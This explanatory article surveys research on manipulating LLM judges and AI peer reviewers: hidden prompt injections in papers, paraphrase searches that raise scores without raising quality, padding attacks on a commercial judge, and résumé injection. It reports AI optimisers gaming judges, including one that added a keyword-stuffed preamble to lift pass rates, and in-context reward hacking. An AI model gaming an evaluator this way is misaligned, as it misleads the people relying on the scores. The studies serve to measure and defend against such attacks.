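If humans make the final decision, a higher AI score doesn't by itself get a paper accepted. How well this protects against manipulation depends on when they see the AI review. Lin Li and colleagues worry that an inflated review could influence the area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision, but they didn't measure the effect on any human decision.

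A conference can reduce this risk by showing the AI review late, as AAAI will in 2027. In EMNLP's 2026 experiment, only authors see the AI review, and only after they have replied to their human reviewers. Authors gain nothing by gaming it, but it also can't help the conference make its decisions.

Human judgement offers less protection when an AI score determines which papers people read, as at Agents4Science. Experts there could still reject a weak paper that had reached them through clever wording, so the manipulation directly wasted only their time. But they didn't see good papers that fell just short of the cutoff because their authors had written cautiously. A conference could reduce that risk by also sending experts a random sample of low-scoring papers, which would show how often the AI score is wrong.

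### Defences built for hidden instructions

Several defences target a different attack, in which the author hides instructions for the AI reviewer in the paper. *SafeReview* (2026) trains two models against each other. One learns to write hidden instructions that raise a paper's score, and the other learns to rate papers properly despite them. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) introduces PaperGuard, a benchmark and defence that covers manipulated images as well as text.

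The same kind of training might work against paraphrase if the attacking model rewrote abstracts instead of writing hidden instructions. It would be harder to decide which changes the judge should learn to ignore, because a clearer abstract sometimes deserves a higher score, whereas a hidden instruction should never affect it. Researchers would need pairs of texts that human experts consider equally good, and none of the rewriting studies has collected expert ratings of both versions.

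### What do the rules forbid?

Conferences have clear rules against hidden instructions. Under ICML's 2026 call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, authors may use LLMs to help with writing or research, but prompt injection will lead to rejection without review. Lin Li and colleagues report that CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, and ICLR treat hidden prompts as collusion. At ICML, the penalty for abusing peer review can extend to an author's other submissions and to those of co-authors.

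Baumann's and Yang's teams both say that rewriting a paper to raise its score from an AI reviewer breaks none of these rules. An author may use a language model to improve an abstract, ask for several versions and choose the best one. A paraphrase search repeats these steps hundreds of times, guided by a judge's score. The rules do apply when a rewrite adds false content. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, so the invented experiment that Baumann and colleagues found in a laundered paper would be misconduct even if the author hadn't noticed it.

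A conference could ban optimisation against AI reviewers, but the ban would be hard to enforce because the finished abstract doesn't show how the author chose it. The ban would also have to distinguish between asking a chatbot for feedback twice and running a search with two thousand reviews. A requirement to disclose such searches would also be hard to enforce, because it relies on authors to report themselves.

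Rules for reviewers are easier to enforce and may do more to make the attack pointless, because there is no AI judge to optimise for if no reviewer pastes a paper into a chatbot. ICML watermarked the PDFs it sent to reviewers to catch those who used an LLM after agreeing not to, and flagged about 1% of all reviews. Baumann and colleagues, however, consider such a policy impossible to enforce.

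## Does the same weakness appear when LLM judges score other kinds of writing?

Employers increasingly use LLMs to screen job applications, and developers use LLM judges to grade the output of other AI systems. Researchers seem to have tried iterative paraphrase search on these judges much less than on AI reviewers. In the few experiments so far, scores often rose faster than quality, but one commercial judge's scores were hard to raise by rewriting alone.

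### What does Goodhart's law predict?

Researchers often explain such results with Goodhart's law. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, cite Marilyn Strathern's version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that if an optimiser can find what raises a score, and raising the score takes less effort than doing the task better, then enough optimisation tends to raise the score without improving the work.

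Let V(x) again be the expert merit of version x, and let f(x) now be the judge's average score over many readings, on the same scale, which leaves luck out. The judge's error is b(x) = f(x) − V(x). When an author replaces x with x′, the score changes by

f(x′) − f(x) = [V(x′) − V(x)] + [b(x′) − b(x)]

A rise in the judge's score combines real improvement in the document with growth in the judge's error. A search that keeps the highest-scoring version can't separate the two because it uses only the total score. By Goodhart's law, error should account for more of the gain as the text gets harder to improve, and in the worst case the score rises while quality falls.

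Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an inaccurate score isn't necessarily exploitable. If a judge gives every document one point too many, rewriting doesn't change the error, so only a better text can raise the score. An author can exploit the error only if it varies with something the author can change.

### Application essays revised for a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), which came about eighteen months before Kaneko's paper on PAA, found that quality fell despite a high score. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. A second copy then rewrote the essay. The loop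 ran five times and kept every revision, so the final score was not chosen as the highest of several.

The team also hired 23 people with backgrounds in the humanities. Three of them scored each version using the same rubric, and none saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to the human scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the humans', and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores either stopped improving after the first revision or eventually fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

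The inflated scores in the essay experiment may come largely from the conversation, in which the judge asked for changes and then rated an essay that included them. When Pan's team had a third copy of the model score each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. An AI reviewer in a PAA search also reads each draft afresh, so the comparison with peer review is less direct than it seems.

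Jane Pan and colleagues tested this by varying how many earlier rounds each copy could read. When the writer and the judge could both read one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger when both could read three. When one could read a single round and the other could read three, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, that is weak evidence that it had disappeared. The third copy also never guided the revisions, so the experiment doesn't show how closely a judge without the conversation would match human scores if it did guide them.

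GPT-4's better results suggest that stronger models might solve the problem. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, studied loops such as one that revised tweets to get more engagement and made them more toxic. It concludes that neither larger models nor better prompts prevent such harm. But that paper looked for harmful side effects, whereas Jane Pan's team compared two sets of scores for the same qualities, so both findings could be right.

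Later work has found a similar problem with answers that are either right or wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model learned, from its own attempts, to produce answers that an LLM judge would accept. The judge had no answer key, and its false-positive rate was 71.9%. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, the rate fell to 1.2%. This remedy won't transfer easily to application essays, because they have no correct answer for the judge to work out beforehand.

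No one seems to have rerun the essay experiment with newer models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the current ones.

### An agent that picked up the judge's vocabulary

Wahi describes a clearer case of wording alone raising a score. In a company's contract-review software, an AI agent decides whether a clause breaks a policy, marks the offending words and writes an explanation. An LLM judge then compares the explanation with a human reviewer's. Another model, the optimiser, keeps rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the agent's scores.

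The optimiser found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so it told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty contract clauses. This fits Goodhart's law, since repeating the terms was much easier than improving the contract review.

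The original pass rate may have been too low, though. In another example, the same kind of judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase, so some of the explanations that passed after the change may have deserved to pass before it. Wahi reports no human ratings that could show how many. The suites with this kind of scoring were also small, with fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% must come from a different total, such as 10 or 15.

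Wahi also tried to make a different judge, which rated the quality of software code, more accurate by rewriting its prompt. Because this judge rated code, the results bear only indirectly on prose. The table shows how often the judge's ratings matched the reference ratings of 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
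| 1 | None | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one type of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another type of fault | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions achieved almost nothing. The one clear improvement came in the sixth round, which changed only the order of the output. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore advice but can't write its score first if the format puts the explanation first. However, the improvement over the starting prompt was only three directories out of 54, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54. Putting the explanation first also doesn't make a judge immune to wording, since the AI reviewers that Lin Li and colleagues attacked already wrote their reviews before their overall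 ratings.

Wahi mainly recommends letting fixed checks overrule the judge. In the final version of the system, an LLM auditor reads each proposed change to the agent's instructions, but the system keeps a change only if the agent's measured pass rate doesn't drop. In about fifty rounds, the auditor approved six changes that made the agent worse, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A conference can't run a similar check on abstracts, because no program can measure whether an abstract's claim to novelty is fair.

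### Did rewriting or padding fool Alibaba's judge?

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Songze Li and colleagues (2025) attacked Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, a commercial LLM judge, with only black-box access. The service scores an answer from 0 to 10 on accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and adds an overall score.

They first tried several standard tricks on one flawed answer, such as telling the judge to ignore its instructions, along with the original version of the jailbreaking method PAIR. The scores hardly changed. They then had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, run a search designed for this service. It repeatedly rewrote the answer, guided only by the returned scores, and kept the original errors. This search was the part of the experiment most like PAA, and it produced no stable rise in the score.

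The scores changed a lot only when the team added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the end of the rewritten answer. As the total length varied, PAI-Judge's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8. PAI-Judge Plus, a second version of the service, gave about 1 at 1,005 and 1,585 characters and about 8 at 2,000.

A judge whose score depends this much on padding has a serious fault, but a paraphrase search exploits a different one. Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain this fault, because the score was a poor measure before anyone targeted it. The team doesn't describe testing the padding on the original answer, so the rewriting may have contributed nothing. The evidence also comes from a single answer, and a stronger attacking model might have done better, as larger models generally did in Kaneko's experiments.

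Songze Li and colleagues also built a larger test, RobustJudge, with 15 attacks on judges of translations, summaries, code and exam-style answers. Its main measure tries to separate an inflated score from a better answer:

net inflation = (change in score ÷ 10) − change in measured quality

This estimates the second bracket in the equation above. An automatic comparison with a good reference answer measures the quality of translations and summaries. An attack counts as successful if net inflation is above zero, and the strongest attack succeeded in 94.55% of cases. This criterion is generous because an attack that damages the text and leaves the score unchanged also succeeds. The strongest attack also inserted fixed deceptive text, so its success is weak evidence about paraphrasing.

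When judges had to choose between a good reference answer and a bad one altered to mislead them, they failed to choose the good one 69.6% of the time for text summaries, compared with 28% to 31% for logic, maths and factual knowledge. These figures include mistakes the judges would have made without an attack, but they suggest that judges are easier to mislead when quality is partly a matter of opinion, as it is with most prose.

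### Revising papers for a score without meaning to cheat

Even an honest author can end up with a text fitted to a judge. Several research groups have built systems that try to improve papers by revising them to raise an AI reviewer's score.

Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built APRES, which first searches for review criteria that predict how often a paper will be cited. One LLM then scores a paper on those criteria, and another edits it over up to 120 rounds, working from the best version so far. The prompt forbids changes to the results, and the software blocks edits to tables. Zhao's team acknowledges that these limits can't guarantee unchanged content, since an edit could still misdescribe a method.

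Unlike the studies of deliberate attacks, this study includes a blind human comparison of both versions. For each of 364 papers, three people who had or were working towards a machine-learning doctorate compared the original with the revision. A majority preferred the revision for 287 papers, or 79%. (The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 70.1% to 79.0%, but with those numbers the interval should be about 75% to 83%.) So revising a paper to raise an LLM's score can produce a version that experts prefer, and at least part of the gain in score can be deserved.

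The result doesn't show that the whole rise in score was deserved, because readers chose between two versions without rating how much better one was. They may also have missed claims that had become too strong. The repeated search raised the average gain for borderline papers from 1.46 points to 3.33, but readers judged only the finished revisions, so they may not have seen any benefit from the changes that added the extra 1.87 points. Goodhart's law suggests that at least part of that extra gain is error.

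AGON, a system that carries out whole research projects, ran into the problem in an obvious form. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, report that models from several companies gave high scores to a draft whose abstract struck human readers as absurd. It opened with "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted" and followed that with a stock contrast about what the work was and wasn't. The team describes its goal as

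d* = the draft d in H with the highest reviewer score

where H is the set of drafts that read like human scientific writing. After each rewrite, three auditors look for passages that fall outside H, and the writing model has to fix them before the next review. But the auditors are language models too, so they may share some of the reviewer's tastes. Sun's team gives no human ratings of the audited papers, and the absurd abstract is a single anecdote.

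*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a system that can change a paper's evidence as well as its wording. It edits code, runs new experiments and rewrites the paper, but must keep the central idea. The AI reviewer has no memory of earlier versions, which avoids the shared conversation of the essay experiment. The system revised thirty ICLR papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds. The average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53 with the system's own reviewer and from 5.50 to 6.15 with an outside AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions. Both final averages use each paper's best version, so chance inflates them somewhat.

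The revised papers' scores rose a bit more than half as much with the outside reviewer as with the original one, similar to what happened when other judges scored Kaneko's optimised abstracts. But many of these papers had added real experiments, so a smaller gain with a new judge doesn't prove manipulation. AI reviewers also share many preferences, so a gain that persists with a new judge doesn't prove the paper is good. Vats and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers.

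*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference that gave authors repeated chances to revise. LLM reviewers scored 100 human papers and 100 LLM-written ones, and the system revised those that averaged below 6. After one revision, the average score of the revised human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02, and that of the revised LLM-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09.

Regression to the mean probably explains part of each rise. Even if the first scores had been pure noise, the human papers would have risen only 0.28 points, to the overall human average of 5.94. They rose 0.36, so the revisions probably account for some of the gain. For the LLM-written papers, whose overall average was 6.21, the same reasoning can't rule out that luck explains the whole rise.

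Human annotators checked the reviewers' complaints about 22 LLM-written papers. Of the 174 complaints that changing the text could have fixed, the revisions improved on 81, or 47%. The annotators didn't rescore the whole papers, so they could have missed new problems. The papers also had a more basic flaw that no rewriting could fix, because a model had predicted their results to save time instead of running the experiments. The AI reviewers still accepted 78% of these papers in the first round.

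### Job applications, exam answers and grant proposals

Researchers have rarely tested this weakness directly on other documents that people submit for a decision, and have mostly run simpler tests. The essay experiment by Jane Pan's team is the closest equivalent for student writing, and there seem to be no comparable paraphrase searches on job applications or grant proposals.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text to résumés without adding any qualifications. This reliably improved an applicant's rank when the applicants were similarly qualified and few of them did it. The advantage shrank quickly as more applicants did it, and disappeared when it became common. A ranking limits the damage because applicants can't all move up, whereas all their scores could rise above a fixed pass mark.

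*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested something closer to paraphrase and found that LLM screening was sensitive to presentation. It used five résumés for each of 102 candidate profiles: a standard one, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one polished by AI and one with a scrambled layout. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill, and 505 of the 510 passed. This check is stricter about content than PAA's similarity filter, and it is possible because a résumé consists largely of facts that software can list.

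Two other studies, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), also had a model reword résumé text without changing the qualifications. In all three studies, the rewriting model received no scores, so the results can reveal scoring errors that depend on wording, but not how much larger a search could make them.

*Important** You should give me full credits!* (2026) describes an attack on automatic exam grading in which the attacking model receives its earlier attempts with the grader's marks, much as in PAA. But the model is searching for a better prompt injection, a single passage to add to the end of every student's answer, and it leaves the answers themselves unchanged.

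*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests whether LLM reviewers notice when a grant proposal has been deliberately made worse. The researchers took real proposals to EPSRC, a British research funder, and weakened them in six respects, including the budget, the timeline and the clarity of the writing. A reviewer that misses a damaged budget is unreliable, but the experiment doesn't test whether an applicant could raise the score of an intact proposal by rewording it.
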